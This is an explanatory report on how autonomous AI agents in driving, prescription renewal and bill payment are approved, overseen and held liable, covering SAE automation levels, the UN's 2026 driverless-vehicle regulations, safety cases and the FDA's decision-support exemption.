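# Autonomous AI agents in finance, healthcare and driving: approval, oversight and liability

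## What autonomous agents do in the three sectors and how their safety is regulated

An autonomous agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include the software that drives a driverless car, a program that renews a patient's prescription and sends it to the pharmacy, and a program that pays a household's bills. Driving, medicine and banking were heavily regulated long before such systems existed, and lawmakers wrote most of the rules for human professionals who make decisions or for products that only advise them. Anyone who wants to use an agent in these sectors has to get permission, collect evidence that it is safe, arrange for someone to monitor it, and know who is liable if it hurts somebody.

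The word "agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that people apply it to systems that call a software tool, pursue a multi-step objective, or adapt over time, though these need quite different tests. For safety regulation, it is more useful to ask how often a person checks what the system does. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, include this in their definition of an agentic system, in which human oversight happens "at a frequency substantially lower than the action frequency". However, they restrict the term to systems built on large language models, which is too narrow for a report that also covers driving.

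An advisory tool might warn a doctor that two drugs interact or suggest that a customer move $200 into savings, but it leaves any action to the doctor or customer. Engineers call an arrangement human-in-the-loop when a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect, and human-on-the-loop when an agent acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. A chatbot and an agent can use equally good models, but their errors have different consequences. Someone can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, as Syed and colleagues note, while the same error inside a bank account or a clinical workflow becomes an action that may be hard to reverse, and the agent may repeat it before anyone notices.

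### Three running cases

Three invented cases make the sectors easier to compare.

The robotaxi carries paying passengers around one mapped district of a city, with no driver. Staff in a remote centre can answer its requests for help, but they do not steer it. Under the EU's rules for driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a "remote intervention operator" likewise may ask the vehicle to stop safely or confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary vehicle proposes, but may not drive it.

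The renewal agent serves patients who already take a medicine. It checks that the medicine is on a fixed list, asks about side effects and other drugs, and then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the request to a doctor. Doctronic, a close real counterpart, has operated in Utah since January 2026, covers about 190 medicines and charges $4. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a blog post relaying data published by the Utah broadcaster KUER, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made from January through September, or about a quarter.

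The payments agent pays a customer's bills as they fall due and moves any money above a set cushion into savings. Either the customer's bank or an outside company might run it. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that major US banks were detecting outside agents in customers' accounts in October 2026, and that these agents often had access because customers had given out their usernames and passwords. That month, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said within one week that outside agents may not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). JPMorgan was meanwhile building its own automatic cash sweep.

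The cases differ in how fast the agent acts. The EU regulation separates driving functions that play out over milliseconds, such as braking for a sudden hazard, from those that play out over seconds, such as choosing a lane. Nobody could approve each action at that speed. But a doctor could approve every prescription renewal and a customer could approve every transfer, and until recently they did, so leaving out the approval in medicine and finance is a choice. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue more generally in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can decide how much autonomy to give an agent separately from how capable it is.

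### Scales of autonomy

In driving, engineers and regulators widely share a scale of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines its six levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
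| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, ready to take over at any time |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does all the driving under set conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | High driving automation | Does all the driving under set conditions, and copes if nobody takes over | Need not respond |
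| 5 | Full driving automation | Does all the driving wherever a human driver could | Need not respond |

The standard calls a system at levels 3 to 5 an automated driving system (ADS), which is hardware and software that does the whole driving task. The robotaxi is at level 4 because it needs no driver but works only in its district. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels. It also describes the role the design gives the person, regardless of what the person actually does. In SAE's example, someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, and is neglecting that role.

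Level 2 partly fits the definition of an agent, because nobody approves each steering correction, but it is excluded because the system does only part of the driving task. The driver has to supervise throughout and be ready to take control "with or without warning", according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. *Driving Automation Definitions*, an online gloss on the SAE standard, gives a test: if you have to pay attention, you are still driving. Level 3 counts as an agent by the same test, although a person must be available to take over.

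Medicine and finance have no agreed scale for autonomy, only proposals. Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines a different five, from A0 to A4. At A1 a system may only analyse and recommend, at A2 it acts after a person approves, at A3 it acts alone within fixed bounds, and at A4 it can also delegate to other agents. The paper states that these levels are specific to its own framework.

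Part of the reason is probably that driving is a single task with a short list of parts. The EU regulation names six: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. It leaves out choosing the destination. A list that short is hard to imagine for practising medicine or managing someone's money. The human role is also less clear outside driving. In an ordinary car, one person is both user and supervisor, but the renewal agent is used by a patient and supervised by a doctor. Either could be the "approver" on Feng's scale.

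A single product can also change level over time. In the Utah pilot, as Nonalgorithmic describes its design, a doctor must check the first 250 requests for each group of medicines before the renewals go out. A doctor checks the next 1,000 only after the renewals have gone out, and from then on the system works alone unless its own rules call for a clinician. On the A0 to A4 scale, a group of medicines would move from A2 to A3 at request 251, while another group might still be at A2.

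### Four kinds of legal control

Law has four main ways of controlling systems like these, and all three sectors use some mixture of them.

An authority can examine a product before anyone may use it, as the EU does for driverless vehicles through type approval. The manufacturer documents the system and the evidence that it is free of unreasonable risk, an approval authority or its technical service assesses both, and the certificate covers vehicles of that type. Many medical devices, which can include software, go through a similar review. US vehicle law also regulates the product, but manufacturers themselves certify that a vehicle meets the federal standards.

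Supervisors hold the bank itself responsible for controlling its risks, and no authority approves each program it runs. Controlling those risks includes model risk management, the practice of listing, validating, challenging and monitoring the quantitative models a bank relies on. Management must control an agent along with the bank's other risks. The refusals of October 2026 fit this pattern because each firm decided for itself what it would let into its customers' accounts.

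Licensing is the main control on doctors. US state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals, and Utah could admit Doctronic only through a "regulatory sandbox", which lets state officials waive laws for a company testing new technology (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Associated Press). Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, described the result to Perrone as "giving something that is not human a medical license".

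Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a court decides who pays or the parties settle. It doesn't depend on advance approval, so it can cover harms that no regulator foresaw, but the injured person usually has to prove that someone was at fault or that a product was defective. Companies can also divide the cost beforehand by contract. PYMNTS reported that Bank of America is writing liability rules with the developers of agents.

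Regulation therefore relies mainly on product rules for vehicles and medical devices, organisational duties for banks, and licences for doctors, with liability underlying all three. But vehicle law has always required drivers to be licensed too. Without a human driver, product approval must also assess driving ability, as the driving test does for people. The EU regulation uses the human driver as its standard by defining unreasonable risk as a level of risk to occupants and other road users higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

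### Where an agent breaks the shared assumption

All four kinds of control assume that an identifiable person takes or approves each consequential decision. Under traditional vehicle standards, a driver handles whatever the designers did not foresee. Bank controls rely on an employee to authorise a payment or a customer to order it. Licensing works only if the licence holder makes the decisions. A negligence claim depends on showing that somebody was careless.

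The first difficulty in regulating an agent is classifying it. The renewal agent looks like a medical device, because it is software with a clinical purpose, but it also looks like a prescriber. In Utah's Doctronic pilot, the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and the state's medical licensing board both had some claim to decide the question, but neither did. Five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the pilot as of July 2026. The head of the licensing board told Perrone that he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news, and eleven board members asked the state in March to halt it. The FDA had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), another printing of Perrone's story.

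Agents are also hard to test because they meet situations their designers never anticipated. A brake test measures one property under conditions that engineers can repeat. An exam samples what a doctor knows, and years of supervised training cover much of the rest, but an agent has no equivalent training. Older product standards may also assume that there is a driver. *Technical Translation Research* (2025), from the US vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, evaluated 81 federal standards to establish how they apply to designs such as driverless vehicles and where manufacturers might struggle to show that they comply.

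Agents work between human checkpoints, so a fault can persist across many steps before anyone sees it. Having a person review every step is an imperfect solution, which Syed and colleagues associate with approval fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly.

Licensing rarely had to deal with sudden change, because a doctor stays much the same from week to week. With robotaxis, one software update can alter a whole fleet overnight. The payments agent may be built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that another company supplies and can replace. The EU regulation addresses part of this problem by linking each approval to an identification number for the relevant software.

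Assigning blame for an agent's action depends partly on records of who acted. Two industry leaders warned at a June 2026 conference that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). If a customer has given an agent the password, the bank may see a valid login and little else to show which of them is acting. If the renewal agent renews a drug that a patient should have stopped taking, the injured patient might seek redress from the developer, the clinic that put the agent to use (the deployer), the supplier of the foundation model, or the doctor who wrote the original prescription, and each of them could point to another. Syed and colleagues list the lack of an identifiable liable party as a governance failure of agents. They rate its severity as high, but the rating is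 their own judgement and is not based on measurements.

### The basic terms of assurance

When a system acts without a person vouching for each decision, someone has to vouch for the system in advance. Assurance means producing evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use and having that evidence checked. Four assurance terms, most of them from engineering, recur across the three sectors.

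A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. This is close to the definition for automated vehicles in *safety case* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of BSI, the British standards body. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system "is safe". It leaves out "acceptably", the word that allows for some remaining risk. The robotaxi's safety case might use simulations, test drives and crash records to show that the car is acceptably safe in its district by day and in light rain.

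A safety management system is the set of processes by which an organisation finds, reduces and tracks safety risks over a product's life. It concerns the people who build and run the system, whereas a safety case is an argument about the system itself. Frameworks for automated vehicles borrow heavily from aviation, but Wichner, Wishart and colleagues (2024) caution in *Developing a Safety Management System for the Automated Vehicle Industry* that the two industries differ in many significant ways. The EU regulation requires manufacturers of driverless systems to have a safety management system. According to UN News (2026), the UN driving regulations of June 2026 also require one and call for it to be audited. The company behind the payments agent would have the beginnings of one if a named team traced the cause of every misdirected payment, corrected it and later checked that the correction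 had worked.

An agent's operating limits are the conditions under which an authority or organisation has approved it to act, and the actions it may take. For vehicles, these limits are called the "operational design domain", and the EU definition includes weather and other environmental restrictions, geography, time of day and road features. The renewal agent might be allowed to renew only listed medicines for adults at an unchanged dose, and have to refer all other requests to a doctor.

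In medical device law, the rules that apply to a product depend largely on its intended use, which is what the maker says the product is for. The renewal agent may face lighter rules if its maker says it drafts renewals for a doctor to sign than if its maker says it issues them, even if the code is the same.

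## Getting a driverless vehicle approved

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules (WP.29) adopted the first global regulations for vehicles that do all of the driving. The two regulations, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) and UN Regulation No. 185 (R185), share the same technical core. As of early December 2026, neither has taken legal effect for manufacturers. A company that wants to run the robotaxi in California today needs state permits and has to meet federal vehicle standards, which do not cover how well the car drives.

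### Two regulations for two legal systems

WP.29 works under two treaties because countries regulate vehicles in different ways. The 1958 Agreement mostly serves countries with type approval, such as the EU's members, Japan and South Korea. R185 falls under this treaty. Once the regulation applies, participating countries recognise each other's approvals, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A robotaxi type approved in Germany should therefore not need a second technical approval in Japan.

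GTR 26 falls under the 1998 Agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country may write into its own law, including countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The United States voted for it. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a member country should then start adopting all or part of the text, and must give WP.29 written reasons if it decides that it cannot. This duty is weak, and the law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its regulations.

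R185 is legally still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of it on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will enter into force around 30 January 2027, except in countries that have objected or temporarily opted out. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), published in July, wrongly gave the wait as only about a month.

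China's own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an online database of vehicle-rule documents. China's delegate told a WP.29 working party that the standard builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In the EU, manufacturers can already seek approval under the European Commission's 2022 regulation.

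### What the manufacturer has to show

Both UN regulations apply from SAE level 3 upwards. The manufacturer must describe the system's operating limits, including the speed limits on its roads and the other road users it will meet. According to Shoosmiths' *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, the car must handle normal traffic, critical situations and its own failures within those limits. If it can't continue and nobody is available to take over, it must enter a "mitigated risk condition", which would usually mean stopping somewhere safe.

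The system must not pose an unreasonable risk and must drive no worse than a "competent and careful" person would, as described in the account of the January draft in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Some summaries omit "careful", but the word arguably makes the UN benchmark stricter than the EU's 2022 regulation, which compares the system with manually driven vehicles in similar services, including some with tired or drunk drivers. Sidley quotes a requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and notes that the draft GTR sets no quantitative performance requirements.

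An assessor examines the company as well as the car. The company's safety management system must cover development, production, deployment and the years afterwards, and independent auditors from inside and outside the company must review it periodically. For the robotaxi, an auditor might pick one report of late braking sent by the remote centre and check who received it, how long the engineers took to find the cause, and who had the authority to take the cars off the road in the meantime.

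The evidence about the car comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, because each has gaps that the others can partly fill. A simulator can run thousands of versions of a child stepping out between parked cars. Track tests use the real car and a child dummy, but only for a few hundred runs. Driving on public roads exposes the car to situations that nobody thought to script, though dangerous ones are rare.

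Simulated evidence is unreliable if the simulator is inaccurate, for example because its rain doesn't blur the camera image as real rain does. Manufacturers must therefore show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet what UN News calls "strict credibility criteria". They could do this by running the same scenario on the track and in the simulator and comparing the results. If the real car stops 4 metres short of the dummy and the simulated car stops 9 metres short, the simulator overstates the margin by 5 metres, and the manufacturer shouldn't count any simulated near miss closer than that as a success. The authority can ask for demonstrations or more tests if it finds the evidence unconvincing.

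All of this goes into the safety case, which the manufacturer submits as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. A type-approval authority reviews it under R185, while the reviewer under GTR 26 depends on the country. The car also needs a data storage system that records safety-related events, resists tampering and provides its data in a standard format. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the fleet, investigate problems, report critical and significant occurrences to the authorities and correct the safety case where experience contradicts it.

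### What US federal law and California require today

In the US, the federal government is responsible for vehicle standards, exemptions from them and defects, while states pass their own laws on automated vehicles (Balk, 2026, *"Driver-Out" Readiness*, written for NHTSA). The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and wipers. If a robotaxi is an ordinary production car with sensors added, its manufacturer certifies that it still meets those standards, and no federal official assesses its driving before it carries passengers.

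A car with no steering wheel or pedals is harder to certify because some standards assume there is a driver. For example, they require a display of the gear position and wipers that keep the windscreen clear. NHTSA proposed in March 2026 to lift these requirements for automated cars without manual controls, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). In the meantime, a manufacturer can apply for an exemption, for instance by showing that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards. The statute generally limits an exemption on that ground to 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox, which builds a robotaxi without manual controls, has received one for commercial use, according to a list kept by the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, AAMVA's *2026 Federal Rules & Regulation* (2026).

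NHTSA changed how it handles these exemptions in June 2025. It can now attach an "operational authorization" that matches what the driving system can do at the time, and widen or tighten it later without reopening the whole exemption. The authorization closely resembles a driving licence for software, but only a car that doesn't meet an equipment standard needs one. A robotaxi that has a steering wheel doesn't need one even if nobody uses the wheel, which is hard to justify on safety grounds.

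On 10 March 2026 NHTSA began work on a federal standard for the driving itself. US law requires such a standard to be objective, with tests that let a manufacturer find out whether its vehicle complies. A safety case depends on an assessor's judgement, so it may not meet that requirement, and the US rule could differ considerably from the UN's. NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* explains that the agency is also replacing its voluntary 2017 guidance chapter by chapter. The proposed chapters include safety cases, safety management systems and remote assistance, and the agency plans to take comments until 31 July 2027.

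The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework. That summer, the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* listed the safety standards and the limits on state and local power as still unresolved.

California therefore decides whether the robotaxi may start operating there. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for testing without one and for deployment, meaning use by the public. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. The DMV's long-standing conditions for deployment require the manufacturer to state the car's operating limits, certify that the car can obey traffic law within them, summarise its testing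 and show that the company could pay $5 million in damages. The car must also record sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision. A revision that the DMV published for comment in April 2025 adds a safety case and a minimum test mileage at each stage, set at 50,000 miles for ordinary cars.

California therefore works more like a licensing authority than a product regulator. It gives an operator permission in stages and can withdraw it, as it did with General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023. But much of what it receives is the manufacturer's own certification.

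### Supervised systems sold as almost driverless

These driverless permits do not apply to a level 2 system that drives from door to door while its owner watches. The new UN regulations do not cover assisted systems such as these, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Assisted systems fall under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which requires the driver to stay engaged in driving.

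A car's level depends on the role that its design gives the human, so a company could avoid the safety case that R185 requires by declaring its car supervised, even if the car drives as well as one that needs a safety case. The company also has a commercial reason to imply that supervision isn't really necessary. In December 2025 the California DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled customers by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for systems that need constant supervision.

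Regulating names has a limited effect because owners also learn from experience. If a car makes no serious mistake for months, many people will probably stop watching it closely, despite the instructions in the manual. Neither the SAE levels nor the split between R171 and R185 specifies when a regulator should treat a system as driverless because its users treat it that way.

### What the engineering standards add

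The UN regulations set goals and leave the engineering to the manufacturer. Four voluntary standards fill in much of the method.

ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a sensor that loses power or a memory error in the braking computer. Engineers rate each possible failure for severity (S1 to S3), for how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter (E1 to E4), and for how hard it would be for the driver or anyone else to prevent the harm (C1 to C3). The ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, and D has the strictest requirements for design and testing. The standard uses a table to assign the level, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 7 is A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D, while lower totals need only ordinary quality control.

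Suppose a loss of power assistance to the brakes could kill someone (S3) in everyday traffic (E4). If almost any driver could cope by pressing harder on the pedal (C1), the ratings add up to 8, which gives level B. In the robotaxi, nobody can press the pedal, so C1 becomes C3, the total rises to 10 and the level becomes D. Without a driver, the same part must meet the strictest requirements, even though it is no more likely to fail.

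ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A working camera may still not recognise a police officer's hand signal because its designers never prepared it for one. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. Engineers then have to reduce the known hazards and search for unknown ones until they can argue that few remain.

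In a letter to developers of driverless systems dated 8 July 2026, NHTSA said it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews, as quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to react to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency", the ISO 21448 term for a design that falls short without any fault, and refused to treat the incidents as rare cases.

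ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to components that use AI. Much of it concerns data. If the robotaxi's network learns to recognise school buses from examples, the manufacturer should specify which examples it needs, such as buses in low sun or half hidden by a truck, and check that the training and test sets contain them. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the whole safety case. It lists the topics that the case for a driverless product must address and calls for an independent assessment. It sets no minimum performance and prescribes no road test, and a manufacturer can follow all four standards without finding out whether its car drives well enough.

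### When one neural network does all the driving

These methods suit software that engineers have divided into parts. In older driving systems, one module finds objects, another predicts how they will move and a third plans a path. An end-to-end system uses a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN working group examine such systems separately. According to the summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan's paper says they respond more flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps. It also warns that it is hard to see how the model decides or to reproduce its behaviour, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident.

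Under ISO 26262, engineers break a large safety requirement into smaller ones and assign each to a part. They could assign "Recognise flashing red lights from 60 metres" to the module that detects objects, then test that module alone. A single network that does all the driving has no part that does only this. If the car then drives past a school bus with its red lights flashing, the engineers may not be able to tell whether it failed to detect the lights or detected them but responded wrongly. The usual remedy is more training, but that can also change how the car behaves at roundabouts, which weakens the evidence they have already collected.

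An end-to-end network is also harder to test in simulation. Engineers can test a separate planning module with a simple list of where the other vehicles are, but an end-to-end network needs realistic images, so the manufacturer has to show that details such as shadows and reflections are simulated credibly.

Engineers can partly remedy this by training the network to output what it has detected, although that output may not reflect what determines the steering. They can also add a conventional program that brakes if the network is about to do something forbidden, but that program needs its own reliable way to detect the bus.

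The Netherlands has proposed a different approach based on an audited "AI management system" that covers data, model development, validation and changes (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). One stated advantage is that regulators would not need product-specific tests for AI. But the evidence would then be less directly about the car, because good processes make a good network more likely without showing that a particular network stops for school buses.

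### A fragment of the robotaxi's safety case

US states generally require drivers to stop for a school bus showing flashing red lights, in both directions on an undivided road. Children may be crossing, so a driverless car needs to follow this rule exactly. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 over how its cars handled stopped school buses.

The robotaxi's top claim might be that, within its district, by day and in light rain, it stops for every such bus and stays put until it is safe and lawful to go. The manufacturer supports this claim by dividing it into smaller ones that it can test. The first concerns how far away the car can recognise the bus's lights. A car that travels at speed v, takes time t to react and brakes at a rate a needs a distance of vt + v²/2a to stop. At 35 miles per hour (15.6 metres per second), with a half-second delay and gentle braking of 3 metres per second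 squared, that is about 49 metres. To stop 6 metres from the bus, the car has to recognise the lights from at least 55 metres away, and the manufacturer chooses 60 metres for the claim.

The figures for the evidence below are invented.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car recognises the flashing lights from 60 metres | At that distance it can stop gently before reaching the bus | 300 track runs with a real bus, 20,000 simulated approaches, recordings from the district | A truck may hide the bus until the car is much closer |
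| It knows when the law requires it to stop | The duty depends on the road layout, which the map contains | A lawyer and an engineer checked every street in the district | Roadworks may change the layout overnight |
| It stays stopped until the lights are off and no child is near | It treats a doubtful signal as a red one | 500 simulated and 50 staged departures, some with a child running back | Remote staff may misread the video and tell the car that the lights are off |

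Even if the car stopped in all 300 track runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the fleet meets 40 stopped buses a day, a 1% rate would mean an illegal pass every two or three days. The simulated approaches could lower that estimate, but only if the simulator reproduces the details that make the real task difficult. For example, the lights alternate once or twice a second, so a single camera frame can show a lamp while it is dark. A simulator that showed the lamps as constantly lit would make the task too easy.

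A good assessor would investigate the doubts in the last column. She might hire a bus, park a truck in front of it and ask the manufacturer to repeat the runs. If the car stopped too late, the manufacturer could make it slow down near anything that might hide a bus, or keep it off school routes at the start and end of the school day. The manufacturer could also argue that a careful human driver would see the bus no earlier. That may be correct, but it depends on what the driver would have done before the bus came into view.

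### Judging a case without a pass mark

There is no agreed way to test whether a vehicle meets the standard of a "competent and careful" driver. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, contains one model of how such a driver responds when another car suddenly cuts in. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. At 60 kilometres an hour, this driver travels about 19 metres before the brakes come on. An automated system should avoid any collision that the model driver would have avoided.

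This works for cut-ins because reaction time decides the outcome. It is less useful near a school, where careful people slow down before there is anything to react to. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, proposed guidance for the new regulations lets a manufacturer use a reference driver, a description of good behaviour or a mixture. The manufacturer must explain how it applied the idea, and no approach is "presumed better". One robotaxi company might compare its car with a reaction-time model and another with data from the safest tenth of taxi drivers. Both could satisfy the regulation while meeting quite different standards.

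The drafters knowingly left room for judgement. Japan's representative told WP.29 that the regulations rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). But a UK paper from September 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found that some requirements in R185 have no matching assessment provision and some assessment provisions match no requirement. It also raised the question of whether to keep the assessment section at all.

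Mutual recognition makes inconsistent judgement more serious, because an approval from an easily persuaded authority still counts in the other countries. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for authorities also apply to those that only receive another country's approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs' session report, the UK delegate replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. An authority without specialists may therefore have to accept a safety case that it could not have assessed itself.

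The manufacturer may not have the whole case either, because many carmakers will probably buy the driving system from a supplier. The UK has explored letting suppliers get separate approval for the system, which would spare suppliers a fresh assessment for every car model. According to the UK's paper, however, suppliers might withhold information and legal responsibility could become unclear.

A guidance document for both regulations went to WP.29's November 2026 session, and regulators and industry have started workshops to compare how they apply the rules. The European Commission has also tested numerical warning signs on a US collection of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. Such measures can show an assessor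 that a fleet is driving too close to other cars, but they cannot determine what distance is acceptable.

### Do manufacturers mark their own work?

The best argument for safety cases is that a fixed test covers only what its designers thought of. If a manufacturer knows that the test uses a yellow bus on a straight road, it can train the car until it passes, and the pass is then little evidence of how the car would handle a bus on a bend. A motorway truck and a city robotaxi also need different tests, and the technology changes faster than regulators can write new ones. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, praised the UN rules for being neutral about both technology and use. A safety case also forces the manufacturer to write down its reasoning, which others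 can then challenge.

Critics answer that the manufacturer picks the claims, the evidence and the imaginary driver it compares its car with. It also wants the approval and knows the car's weak points better than any assessor. Safety cases have failed in this way before. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had already assumed the aircraft was safe, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise that missed the danger.

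Under the UN approach, auditors, the approval authority and reports from the road all check the manufacturer's work, whereas US manufacturers certify themselves against fixed tests, with no advance approval. These checks are a fair defence of the UN approach if the assessor has the expertise to find weak points in that work and the access to test them. It is unknown whether most authorities have both, because nobody has yet received an approval under R185. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, reasonably treats the rules as a beginning and not as "the definitive validation of this technology".

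Regulators can use both. An authority could run its own tests of situations where the right behavior is easy to state, such as a stopped school bus or a fire hose across the road, and keep the variations secret. The safety case would then cover whatever is harder to specify. NHTSA's planned performance standard could supply some of these tests, though its procedures would have to be public. The UN working group could add others in its next round of amendments, but GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the deadline for the final drafts.

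## Getting permission for an agent that diagnoses or prescribes

The company behind the renewal agent first has to work out which authority to ask for permission. If the agent is a medical device, the FDA regulates it for the whole country. If issuing a renewal counts as practising medicine, the company needs permission from each state, because states license doctors. Both can be true at once. The company could also argue that renewing a prescription is paperwork, which neither authority regulates closely.

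### Device, doctor or paperwork

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Congress has exempted some kinds, including administrative software such as billing systems. State laws define the practice of medicine, generally to include diagnosis and prescribing, and forbid unlicensed people to do it. This division between federal and state law works when the FDA can judge the tool and leave its use to a doctor, but an agent that prescribes is both the tool and the professional using it.

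The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has described prescription renewals in two incompatible ways. Its public page on the Doctronic pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, calls them "the kind of administrative work that often slows down clinics". But its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, states that Doctronic is in practice "exercising the clinical judgment" that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. The second description is more convincing. Forwarding a doctor's signed renewal to a pharmacy is paperwork, but deciding that a patient's new dizziness is no reason to stop a blood pressure drug is a clinical decision, even if the answer is nearly always the same.

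Other states have acted against software that poses as a doctor. California's AB 489 prohibits AI systems from misrepresenting themselves as licensed health professionals, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025). Pennsylvania's medical board sued a generative AI company in 2026 for the unlawful practice of medicine. The law firm MG+M's *Curb Your AI* (2026) describes the case as involving chatbot characters with invented personalities. A ban on impersonation doesn't settle whether the renewal agent is allowed, because the agent could identify itself as software and still decide who gets the drug.

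### The exemption for decision support

Much medical software avoids FDA review through an exemption for clinical decision support, which Congress created in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software qualifies only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a device such as a heart monitor.
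2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

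A drug interaction alert can meet all four criteria. The doctor reads that two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding, opens the guideline behind the alert and decides what to do. The renewal agent probably meets the first two, since it works from a patient's answers and pharmacy records. It fails the third because it deals with the patient directly, and because sending a renewal is an action, not a recommendation. It fails the fourth because no professional reviews the renewal before it takes effect. Better explanations would not make the agent exempt. A detailed log might let a doctor review its reasons a week later, but the exemption is meant for software whose recommendations a professional can reject before they affect the patient.

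In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of the exemption. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options was generally a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. However, it still considers whether the software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

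The change helps a company whose software drafts a single renewal for a doctor to sign, but not one whose agent sends the renewal itself. A doctor's signature can therefore let a company avoid device review, so the company has a reason to keep a doctor in the process even if the doctor approves everything within seconds.

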